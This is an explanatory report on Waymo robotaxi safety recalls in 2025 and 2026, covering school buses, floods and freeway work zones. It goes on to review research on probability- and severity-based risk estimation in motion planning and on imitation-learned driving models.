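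The August release probably doesn't account for every violation. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed extended stop arms, which implies that the cars sometimes did so before. Atlanta's school district counted six cases from May 2025 onwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one apparently came before the release.

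### After the school bus fix

Waymo installed new software across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. The cars no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus, and the update also changed other behaviour around buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the cars were now better than human drivers in this area, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

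Violations continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. In a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district listed five such violations that month (Carrier Management, 2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of those cars may have been running the old version, because the rollout took until 17 November. But the rollout can't explain the last of the 20 citations the district had counted as of 1 December, because the district told CBS News that it came after the fix (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

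NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the best-documented later case, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi came upon a stopped school bus facing the other way on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the agent replied.

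The software was right to stop and ask. The agent made the error, but the design relied on a single answer. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are on, and agents get this question wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", there is still about a one in six chance that the signals are on, which is far too high for the car to drive past. The car could have asked a second agent or waited for the arms to fold in.

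NHTSA had already asked about this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The first question is what criteria the car or the remote staff may use to decide to proceed past a stopped school bus.

Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. In Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator says it opened the query because most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*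 (2026).

Both sides could be right, since the November 2025 software may have failed and later changes may have worked. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, so citations there are a fairly good measure of violations. The district counted 20 citations in roughly the first three and a half months of the school year. At that pace, it would have counted about 25 more in the school months between April and early November 2026. There were none, which is good evidence of improvement. It is weaker evidence for districts without cameras, where someone has to see the car and report it.

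Whether Waymo's cars were ever better than human drivers around school buses is harder to settle. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that their record is perhaps ten times worse, based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Waymo reviewed data on human drivers before it decided on the recall but left the figures out of the filing. Peña has said that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026), but that count could include buses that were just driving along, so it can't be used to calculate a violation rate.

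None of the violations caused a collision. Waymo says in its filing that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were fully working while its cars passed the buses. This is a reasonable point, since human drivers are dangerous partly because they aren't looking. But a bus can hide a child until she steps out from in front of it, and no sensor on the car would help much then. There are also too few violations for the lack of collisions to be reassuring. With about 30 known cases, the true chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as one in ten.

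### Slowing down for deep water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

This is the clearest of the three cases, because it is certain from the filing that the car detected the hazard. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It doesn't explain why the road's speed matters, but the likely reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, while most standing water is shallow enough to drive through.

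That trade-off is real, but it favours driving on only when deep water is very unlikely. Suppose that, on the severity scale from section 1, a rear collision has a severity of 20 and driving into deep water has a severity of 60. If stopping brings a 2% chance of a rear collision, its risk is 0.4, and driving on is the better choice only if the chance that the water is deep is below about 1 in 150. When the car's software has already classed the water as potentially impassable, the chance is surely well above that.

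Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, because a slower car is less likely to aquaplane, but it does very little to reduce the danger of deep water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres begins to float when the water is about 28 centimetres above that underside, whatever its speed.

On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather data and map changes. It called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

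### Between the cones

The cause is least clear in recall 26E-035, which concerns freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars failed six times to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

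Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or" a failure to recognise the work zone. Fixing a failure to recognise the closure requires better perception, whereas a car that recognised it and drove in anyway needs different priorities. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars belong in each group or what the other hazards were, though slow or merging traffic is a reasonable guess.

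The two causes could combine at a lane closure. Cones along a closed lane can stand 30 metres apart, so a planner that only checks for free space, like the one in Baidu's public code, would find wide gaps with an empty lane behind them. If the open lane is crowded, the closed one would look safer. The planner would rule it out only if the system recognised that the cones mark a closure, and software with only moderate confidence that the lane is closed may give more weight to avoiding a nearby lorry. A passenger in one of the cars that entered a work zone in May told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

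We can't tell from Waymo's remedy which cause mattered more, because it addresses both. The new software, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, recognises work zones better and gives them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone. This last change is probably the most useful, because it works even when the detection is uncertain. A car that brakes hard at once still needs about 53 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 11 from 30 mph.

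### November 2026 on the freeways

Waymo began to return its cars to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, gives both dates. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

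The robotaxi's manoeuvre was dangerous because of why the vehicles ahead were moving slowly. If they had been lorries, it would have made some sense, since overtaking a slow vehicle is normal on a freeway. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still miss the context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo almost certainly knew about the issue. When it opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, one of its engineering directors named construction and police activity among the things that can be different there, as Baron reported at the time.

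On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from driving themselves on all freeways in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It said that the Route 101 events involved no injuries or collisions and were "largely isolated incidents".

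It is hard to call these events "isolated" when there were so many. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, 26E-086, this time because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the ban. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and again there were no collisions. Waymo had no software fix yet, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

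The DMV regards the November entries as a continuation of the events in May, which Waymo's corrections had failed to stop. Waymo filed a separate recall and attributed the new entries to unusual circumstances, so it may consider them a different fault. If the DMV is right, the June software didn't work; if the fault was different, the software worked but addressed only part of the problem. The public documents don't contain enough detail to decide which explanation is correct.

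Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The software apparently stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo had already finished updating its cars on 6 November.

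### Why one fix can disturb another

A planner has to compare each hazard with all the others, so changing the weight of one changes many decisions. If it weighs a total of 20 kinds of hazard and other concerns, 190 pairs can conflict. Engineers who correct how it weighs one pair have to recheck the others, including pairs that rarely occur together on the road.

A fix for one failure in work zones can cause another. Suppose a lorry stops suddenly in front of a robotaxi on a freeway, beside a closed lane. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 50% chance of a crash with a severity of 60, so the risk is 30. If it swerves into the closed lane, it has a 5% chance of hitting a worker, with a severity of 90, so the risk is 4.5. The car should swerve. But suppose developers, to stop cars driving between cones, had made the software multiply any harm in a work zone by ten. Swerving would then score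 45, so the car would stay in its lane and face the 50% chance of a crash. Tests with only ordinary traffic and a row of cones would not reveal this problem.

Ranking one rule strictly above another avoids this kind of calculation, and Waymo's school bus fix sounds like it does that. A strict order is easier to check than a set of weights, but it can still handle some situations badly. For example, if an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi waiting for a school bus, the robotaxi might block the ambulance under the new priorities, whereas it might have driven off past the children under the old ones. A good driver would probably creep to one side and stop again, but neither rule describes that.

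The August 2025 release shows that a fix to one part of the software can also cause failures in another. The engineers who changed the prediction software may not have touched anything to do with school buses. Koopman argues that if the violations were new, Waymo's millions of earlier miles were no guide to them, much as Cruise's earlier miles were no guide to its bus crash. He also says he would expect end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, though he doesn't claim that this was the cause here. In a large network, the same parameters affect many behaviours, so retraining it to handle buses can change how it drives in other situations.

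Robotaxis usually ask a human when priorities conflict, but then they must also weigh how long to wait for an answer. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, and waited until someone replied. According to Waymo's submission to the state utilities regulator, CPUC, requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm and replies slowed down. The cars' caution led them to block streets. If Waymo had responded by making its cars wait less, mistakes like the one in Austin three weeks later would have become more likely.

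### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

When a company can't yet correct how its cars weigh a detected hazard, it can restrict the conditions in which they drive so that they don't encounter that hazard. This is quick and works even if nobody understands the cause of the error. For example, Waymo's driverless cars won't enter closed freeway lanes as long as they stay off freeways.

Restrictions on where the cars drive work only if someone knows about the hazard before the car gets there. After the Phoenix events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. A month later, seven cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area. The flood restrictions failed in the same way on 20 May, when a sudden storm hit Atlanta. An empty robotaxi got stuck in the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and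 before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A burst water main would give no warning. Waymo didn't answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how the cars would respond to one (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

The same newspaper's videographer was riding in another robotaxi that afternoon, and it got stuck three times. It first got stuck when it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that, unlike the car in San Antonio, it hadn't recognised the water. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars got through in the shallower one. Restricting operating conditions doesn't protect a car that is already out when conditions change,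 so the car still needs to be able to judge the water.

Restrictions also have drawbacks for both the company and the public. Koopman told the New York Times, according to WFTV, that freeways matter to Waymo mainly because they lead to airports. But people who can't take a robotaxi may drive themselves or call a human driver instead, and if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall, as the company's figures indicate, some of those trips will be more dangerous. This is the best argument against pausing a service over one kind of failure, but it is much weaker against a narrow restriction, which displaces few trips.

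Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would stop for school buses. Waymo declined. The district's police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", as quoted in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025). Over eight hours a day is a lot to give up for one or two violations a week. Koopman points to smaller measures that, as far as he knows, Waymo didn't take, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to route around the buses.

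Waymo has become more willing to suspend service early because of flooding. By 25 May, it had suspended service in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). But on 18 November, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, Waymo paused rides across the Bay Area before the rain arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

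## Would fuller models of probability and severity do better?

Waymo's recalls show that a car can recognise a hazard and still give it too little weight. One possible remedy is to calculate the risk of each path from the probability and severity of what could go wrong, rather than from distances, time limits and hand-set penalties. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but so far they have tested them mostly in simulation. The results also depend on numbers that are hard to know, especially the probabilities of rare events.

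### One choice, three measures

Suppose a car can follow one of two plans. Plan A has a 2% chance of causing harm of severity 1, such as a scraped bumper. Plan B has a 0.01% chance of causing harm of severity 1,000, such as a severe injury.

A planner that uses only probability picks B, which is 200 times less likely to go wrong. A planner that uses expected harm picks A, because A's expected harm is 0.02 (2% × 1) and B's is 0.1 (0.01% × 1,000). But if the engineers had estimated B's severity at 100, its expected harm would be 0.01 and the same planner would pick B.

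Conditional value at risk, a more cautious measure, is the average harm across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1%. If a car makes 10,000 drives under each plan, the worst 0.1% are the worst ten drives. Under plan A, 200 drives end in harm 1, so the worst ten average 1. Under plan B, one drive ends in harm 1,000 and the rest are harmless, so the worst ten average 100.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B, severity 1,000 | Plan B, severity 100 |
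|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

By this measure, A stays better even with B's reduced severity. But the result depends on how much of the tail we choose to average. Over the worst 5% of drives, A scores 0.4 and the milder version of B scores 0.2, so the choice reverses again, in favor of B.

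*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes conditional value at risk for testing driving software in simulation. Its program searches for likely sensor errors that make the simulated car crash, and measures severity by the closing speed at impact. This evaluates software before release and doesn't help a car choose a path. A car that used the measure while driving would have to estimate the tail in a fraction of a second. If it simulated plan B 1,000 times, it would see no accident nine times out of ten and score the plan as harmless.

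### Collision probability

Two cars, each 2 metres wide, are about to pass each other on a narrow road. Their centres will be 3.5 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 1.5 metres. Time to collision is infinite because their predicted paths never meet.

Now suppose the error in the other car's sideways position follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If its standard deviation is 0.5 metres, a collision requires an error of at least three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 740. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the probability is about 1 in 15, so the self-driving car should leave more room.

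The calculation is harder when the other car's heading is also uncertain, because the space a car takes up depends on its heading. The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the computer draws many possible positions and headings at random and counts how many would make the two cars overlap. The estimate varies from one set of draws to the next. If the true probability is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 draws will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%.

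Many planners set a limit on the probability of a collision and reject any path that exceeds it. A limit is easy to explain, but it has to be very low. A car that met 100 other road users an hour, and accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting each, would crash once every 100 hours on average. A limit on probability also ignores severity. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would forbid plan A and allow plan B.

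In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) tested a planner with such a limit in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. They set the limit at 20%, which is far too high for a real road but enough to compare two ways of calculating the probability. With 1,000 random draws per estimate, eight runs of the same scenario produced eight different paths, and in four of them the planner at some point could not find an acceptable path. With a formula that doesn't use random draws, the planner produced the same smooth path every time, which makes faults much easier to find, and it left more room when the uncertainty was greater.

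### From circles to expected severity

The risk estimate that Tolksdorf and colleagues published in January 2026 extends this formula to include severity. It works in four steps:

1. Cover both vehicles with circles. In the main tests each car is 5 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, with three circles along its centre line. The radius is √((5 ÷ 6)² + (2.2 ÷ 2)²), or 1.38 metres, and the centres are 1.67 metres apart. The circles stick out 28 centimetres at the sides, so the method errs towards predicting a collision.
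2. Find the collisions. If the cars' centres are more than 6.1 metres apart, no circles can touch. For each closer position, geometry gives the range of headings at which a circle on one car overlaps a circle on the other.
3. Weight each position and heading by its probability. The method uses bell curves for both. It integrates over the headings exactly and adds up the positions numerically on a grid.
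4. Multiply by severity. With a front, middle and rear circle on each car, there are nine pairs that could collide. Each pair has a severity, which is a hand-set weight multiplied by an energy calculated from the cars' masses and speeds. The weight is 20 when a front hits a middle, 5 when two fronts meet, and 1 otherwise. If several pairs overlap at once, the method averages their severities.

For example, suppose there is a 4% chance that the front of one car hits the rear of the other and a 1% chance that it hits the middle of the other's side, with the same energy in both cases. The risk is 4% × 1 + 1% × 20, or 0.24 units. The side impact contributes five-sixths of the total even though it is only a quarter as likely.

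Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated five collisions. When one car drove into the side of another, the peak risk was 121,000 for an impact at the driver's door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. This ranking follows from the weights they chose, so it shows that the method works as designed but doesn't show that the numbers match real injuries.

Their energy formula also needs improvement. In the simulations, a car travelling at 15 m/s meets one travelling at 5 m/s, either head-on or from behind. The formula adds the squares of the speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts them for a rear-end one, which gives 250 and 200. But the energy that a crash can release depends on the square of the closing speed, which is 400 head-on and 100 from behind. The formula therefore rates the head-on crash as 1.25 times as severe as the rear-end one, when it should be four times as severe.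 Developers could substitute a better formula without changing the rest of the method, and Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest trying more realistic severity models.

There is no separate accuracy figure for the combined risk, but the 2025 study tested the probability part. It compared the circles with a million random draws that used the cars' true rectangular outlines. The circles overestimated the probability in every scenario, as the researchers had proved they would. Using three circles instead of two lowered the estimate by up to 10 percentage points when the cars passed close together, and adding a fourth made almost no further difference. The proof covers only the probability. Averaging the severities could still make the estimated risk too low, and so could a bell curve that doesn't fit the other driver's behaviour.

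One risk estimate with three circles per car takes 0.43 milliseconds on a notebook computer, and severity adds less than 0.01 milliseconds of that. The computer also needs 6.5 seconds for a setup calculation, which it can do before the drive. In the earlier study, Monte Carlo sampling needed about 10,000 draws to give stable results and took 23 times as long as the circle method.

### Risk that accumulates over time

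A collision probability describes one moment, but a planner needs the risk over the next several seconds. Adding up the probabilities for every moment would count the same collision many times. Survival models avoid this by tracking the chance that no collision has happened yet.

In the version by Eggert and Puphal, each future moment has a crash rate, which rises as the predicted distance between two vehicles shrinks. There is also an escape rate, which represents the chance that somebody brakes, swerves or otherwise changes course in time:

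chance of reaching time s with no event = e^−(both rates, added up until s)

risk = crash rate × chance of no event so far, added up over all future moments

Suppose a car will enter a danger zone in 3 seconds and spend one second there. The crash rate is 2 per second inside the zone and zero outside it, and the escape rate is always 0.5 per second. The chance that nobody has escaped before the car enters the zone is e^−1.5, or 22%. If it enters, the chance of a crash is 73%, so the overall risk of a crash is 16%. If the zone is only 1 second away, the overall risk rises to 45%, because people have less time to react.

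Eggert and Puphal, who worked at Honda's European research institute, tested their model on 14 real crashes from a German database. They altered each crash to create a near miss and a harmless encounter, giving 42 scenarios in total. A measure counted as detecting a crash when its risk score passed 0.7.

| Measure | Warning before the crash, car following | Warning before the crash, junctions | False alarms in 28 scenarios without a crash |
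|---|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 |
| Overlap of two bell curves | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 15 |
| Time and distance of closest approach | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 13 |
| Time to collision | 0.76 s | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 10 metres in the 0.7 seconds gained over time to collision. All the measures used the same simple forecast, in which both vehicles keep their speed, so the gain comes from the risk model rather than better prediction. But 14 crashes is a small sample, the researchers set the parameters themselves, and one threshold may not suit every measure. The scores also leave out severity, although a developer could add it.

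### Maps of danger

A risk field assigns a value to every point around the vehicle. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) designed one to imitate how people drive. Their driver's risk field represents how likely the driver believes an event is at each point. The model multiplies the field by the consequences of the event to calculate perceived risk, and a controller steers and changes speed to keep that risk below a threshold.

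In an invented example, a driver passing a parked car sees a 1% chance of hitting it, with a consequence of 100, and a 5% chance of clipping the kerb on the other side, with a consequence of 10. Multiplying each chance by its consequence gives a perceived risk of 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. If the threshold is 1.2, the driver has to act. Moving towards the kerb might reduce the chance of hitting the car to 0.4% and raise the chance of clipping the kerb to 7%, which would lower the total to 1.1.

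Kolekar and colleagues compared the model with published findings on human drivers in seven kinds of situation, including bends, narrow lanes, overtaking and oncoming traffic, and its behaviour agreed with the findings in all seven. This is impressive for one rule, since most driver models cover only one situation. However, the model reproduces the risk that drivers perceive, and drivers can misjudge it. The comparison doesn't show whether a car that used the model would crash less.

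Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, point out that detailed fields take a lot of computing, because the computer has to recalculate them for every frame. They add that many fields give a single fixed value where the future is uncertain, and cope poorly with rare situations. Their own version of Kolekar's field trains a network that picks out hazardous scenes from recordings, and it doesn't drive a car. (Section 7 covers risk fields learned from data.)

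### Whose harm counts

A planner that calculates expected harm has to include somebody's harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate it separately for everyone involved. They start with the sudden change in speed that a collision would cause:

change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × closing speed

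If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A planner that calculated only the harm to the car's passengers would give this collision almost no weight.

Geisslinger and colleagues then convert the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1, using curves fitted to US crash data, one for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, and a bell curve around the prediction represents its uncertainty. Multiplying collision probability by harm gives each person's risk for each path the car could take. The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative.

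Among the remaining paths, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. Its risk score includes the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The score gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives each of them 3.5. The first path has a lower average risk, 3 rather than 3.5, but the two people's risks differ by 4 on that path and by zero on the second. A planner that considers only the average and the difference, with equal weight, picks the second path even though its total risk is higher.

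Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a "selfish" one, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In the 100 riskiest cases for each group of road users, both risk-based planners reduced the estimated risk for everyone. The ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, and only slightly higher risks for the car's occupants.

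The simulated accidents support this less clearly. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users, which the researchers attribute partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. The researchers also left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. The results support including risk in the planner more strongly than they support this way of sharing it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) responds to this work with a planner that can switch whose risk it minimises, so researchers can compare the choices directly.

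### Road users that no sensor has detected

All the methods described so far work only for road users the car has detected. To plan for hidden ones, the car has to assume there might be some where it can't see. One approach is to assume the worst about everything a hidden vehicle could do, which is safe but very slow.

In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what hidden traffic is likely to do. They place imaginary vehicles in the hidden parts of lanes and use a generative model to produce plausible paths for them, steered towards conflict with other traffic. They then build a risk map from the places where these paths concentrate or collide with the car's own path. A second network learns to predict the risk from the road layout and the area the car can see.

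The planner then adds a penalty equal to risk multiplied by the square of the car's speed. In a simplified version with a target speed of 10 m/s, the planner minimises (10 − v)² + R × v², where v is the car's speed in m/s and R is the weighted risk. The best speed is 10 ÷ (1 + R), so a risk of 0.25 slows the car to 8 m/s and a risk of 1 slows it to 5 m/s. The penalty slows the car before anyone appears, which the formulas in section 2 can't do without extra assumptions.

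Jia and colleagues tested the planner on 100 recorded scenes from a public Waymo dataset in which a hidden vehicle interacts with the car.

| Planner | Average shortest time to collision | Frames under 3 s from a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | 3.59 s | 16.3 |
| Predicts hidden vehicles' paths | 4.32 s | 14.4 |
| Limits speed according to where hidden vehicles could go | 4.37 s | 10.6 |
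| Risk map | 7.72 s | 5.4 |

The improvement is large, and much of it comes from the generated traffic. When the network was trained only on the original recordings, the shortest time to collision was 4.91 seconds. The complete network takes 6.7 milliseconds per prediction on a powerful graphics card.

But the test favours slow driving. The car followed a fixed path and controlled only its speed, the recorded traffic couldn't react to it, and none of the four reported measures counts delay, so a car that crawled through every junction could score well. On the researchers' own risk score, the speed-limiting planner did better than theirs, 0.30 against 0.68, which they attribute to its cautious speeds. Also, the imaginary road users are vehicles in lanes, so the method as tested wouldn't account for a child behind a parked car.

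### A prototype that brakes or swerves

The best physical test is in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026). The prototype steers itself along a lane while a human operates the pedals. When it predicts that it will hit a pedestrian, it generates possible braking and swerving paths, estimates the expected severity of each, and follows the one with the lowest total. It can swerve only within its lane.

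On a test track, a dummy moved out from behind an obstruction as the car approached at 50 km/h. When the car had enough time to stop, it braked and avoided the dummy in 64.7% of runs. When the dummy became visible too late for the car to stop, the car swerved and avoided it in 88.2% of runs. But when the dummy was on course to cross just in front of the car without being hit, the car intervened needlessly in half of the runs. That rate would be unacceptable on a city street, where people often cross close to cars, though the test deliberately used a very close pass.

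The team also compared its probabilistic risk estimate with a distance-based one in simulation. The probabilistic estimate made more correct decisions when the pedestrian was going to hit the middle of the car's front, and about as many when the impact was at the corner. Both estimates ran only after a simpler check had predicted a collision from a single forecast of the pedestrian's path, which the researchers drew at random from 100 possible ones. Without that check, the probabilistic estimate did much better in both cases, especially when the pedestrian's movement was very uncertain. A crude first check can therefore make a car miss a hazard even if its risk estimate is careful.

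### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the calculations assume a probability distribution that may not fit. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 90% chance of staying put and a 10% chance of being 3 metres into the road when the car arrives. A single bell curve with the same average and spread gives only a 3% chance, instead of 10%, that the pedestrian is more than 2 metres into the road. Calculating the risk for each behaviour separately and weighting the results by 90% and 10% fixes this, if the prediction software includes both behaviours. Uber's software in Tempe never included the possibility that the woman would cross, so a more sophisticated risk formula would have relied on the same wrong prediction.

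Noisy sensors make this worse. In tests for the braking and swerving prototype, noise like that from the car's sensors made a standard prediction network's errors 5.6 times as large when forecasting 1.1 seconds ahead. Training a network on noisy data limited the increase to 65%, but a planner still needs an estimate of how reliable each forecast is. Section 8 covers how to test this.

The probability of rare events is even harder to estimate, because very different distributions can look similar in ordinary data. An error of more than four standard deviations in one direction has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under a normal distribution. Under a common alternative with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is about 1 in 325. Plan B's 1 in 10,000 lies between the two, so the choice of distribution could decide which plan the car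 follows. Developers can choose the heavier tail to be safe, but then the car will slow down more often for dangers that aren't there.

People also disagree about severity. Geisslinger and colleagues refuse to rank death above a lifelong disability, and their harm scale measures only the chance of a serious injury or worse. A planner that uses this scale can't prefer a broken leg to a death if both count as serious. Still, any planner that trades off hazards makes judgements about their relative severity, even if its developers never write them down, and explicit weights at least let other people object. The weights often don't need to be exact. Plan A has the lower expected harm whenever B's severity is above 200, so engineers who disagree about whether it is 700 or 1,000 would still choose the same plan.

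Computing time is a weaker objection than it used to be. A planner that checked 100 paths against 10 road users at 20 future moments would need 20,000 estimates, or almost nine seconds at 0.43 milliseconds each. It can reduce that time by skipping road users that are too far away to matter and running many calculations at once. The track prototype could assess about 120 swerving paths in its 200-millisecond planning cycle without special optimisation, although it had only one pedestrian to consider.

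### Use in deployed vehicles

None of these studies reports that its model runs in a production car or a robotaxi. Honda researchers developed the survival model and engineers from the supplier Bosch worked on the track prototype, so the industry knows about these methods. That isn't evidence that it sells them. The companies' own descriptions in section 3 are too vague to confirm or rule out that they use something similar. Waymo's planner, for instance, could have learned to weigh probability and severity without any of these formulas.

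No crash data exist for comparing a planner that uses expected harm with one that uses distances and time limits. The simulations give good reason to think a fuller model would lead to better choices when its predictions are sound. In many of the failures in section 4, better predictions would have mattered more than a fuller model.

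## Do learned driving models assess risk or only imitate drivers?

A driving model can learn from human drivers without a formula for risk. If the drivers in its training data slow down beside parked cars, the model will probably learn to slow down there too. It might have learned that parked cars can hide a child, or only that the recorded drivers were usually slow on similar-looking streets. Both kinds of model drive the same way in ordinary traffic, but they differ in situations unlike the recordings, such as when a ball rolls onto a road where drivers normally go fast.

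### Learning from a recorded path

An end-to-end model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and outputs a path for the next few seconds. In imitation learning, developers compare that path with the one a human driver took in the same situation and adjust the network to reduce the difference. For example, the driving model *HERMES* (not the traffic-light study of the same name in section 2) predicts 20 points over five seconds. Its training minimises the average squared distance between those points and the ones recorded from the human driver's path.

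That distance doesn't measure danger. If a human driver passes a cyclist with 1 metre to spare, a model that plans a path 1 metre closer would hit the cyclist, and one that plans a path 1 metre further away would leave twice as much room, but both get the same penalty. *Risk-Aware Self-Consistent Imitation Learning for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving*, by Fan, Li and Wang, notes that a model's closeness to human paths often correlates weakly, or even negatively, with how well it drives in a simulator.

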